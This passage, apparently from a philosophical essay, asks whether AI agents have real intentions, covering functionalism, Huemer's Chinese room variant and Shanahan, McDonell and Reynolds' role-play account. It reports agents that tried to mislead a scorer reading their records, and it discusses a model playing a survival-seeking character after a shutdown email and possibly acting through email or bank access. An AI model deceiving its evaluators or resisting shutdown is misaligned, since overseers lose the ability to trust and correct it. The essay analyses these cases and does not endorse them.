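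A functionalist can also suggest a way to test whether the agents really believed that a scorer would read their records. If they did, convincing fresh copies of the agents that nobody reads the records should change what the copies do. If the copies still looked for ways to mislead the scorer, we would have to explain the agents' conduct by something else, such as a habit from training.

List similarly asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view any given AI system as an intentional agent, one that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. He doesn't think the system's mechanical parts settle the matter, and he quotes Dennett's remark that a human being is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them "a mindless mechanism". If mindless parts can make up a person, they may also be able to make up an AI agent.

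In Huemer's updated version of the Chinese room, someone with a book of 175 billion numbers multiplies and adds for a million years to produce a chatbot's answer, but understands neither the question nor the answer. Huemer concludes that a computer doing the same sums understands nothing either. When people object that brains also do mechanical work, he answers that brains do different work, because a child learns words while looking at the things they describe, whereas the chatbot has only read about sunsets. This difference gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot means what we do by "red", but less reason to doubt that a coding agent has something like a belief that line 40 contains an error, because the agent ran the compiler and changed the line.

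If the functionalists are right, step 1 of the argument from missing intentions is false for at least some systems. Even if they are wrong and these states don't count as intentions, the states still guide the same actions. Whether a machine really has desires may matter a great deal for how we ought to treat it, but the answer would not change a forecast of what the agents would have tried next on 12 July.

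### Playing a part

On another view, a language model's goals are less real than the functionalists suppose. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing how all sorts of people talk, and it continues the conversation as that character would.

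They use the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from having a settled state of mind. A human player thinks of an object and keeps to it. A chatbot may say it has thought of one and answer every question consistently. But if we rerun its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which suggests it had never settled on one. Bratman would say it lacked the commitment that makes something an intention.

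Shanahan and his colleagues don't find this reassuring. A chatbot that plays a character who wants to survive may do what such a character would do, and if it has access to email or a bank account, the effects will be real. A man who sends his savings to a swindler loses the money even if the swindler was only a character the chatbot was playing.

The argument from missing drives also leaves out role-play. Zador and LeCun wrote before most people had used a chatbot, and they were right that no AI had evolved an instinct for survival. But language models learn from the writing of people who did evolve one, including many stories like HAL's, so a model can copy the behaviour without having evolved the instinct. The email about a shutdown in Hinton's example reads like the opening of such a story. If a model continues it in the expected way, the response may reveal more about those stories than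 about the model.

If so, the behaviour should depend heavily on the cues. Developers could then make it rarer by changing what models read in training or what they see in use, which would be much harder with a deep-seated drive. But a model that plays a loyal assistant in a test may play a different role if a customer's files suggest one. Even when it is only playing a role, a language-model agent can do real harm with the tools its operator has connected. Restricting those tools works whether or not the agent means what it writes.
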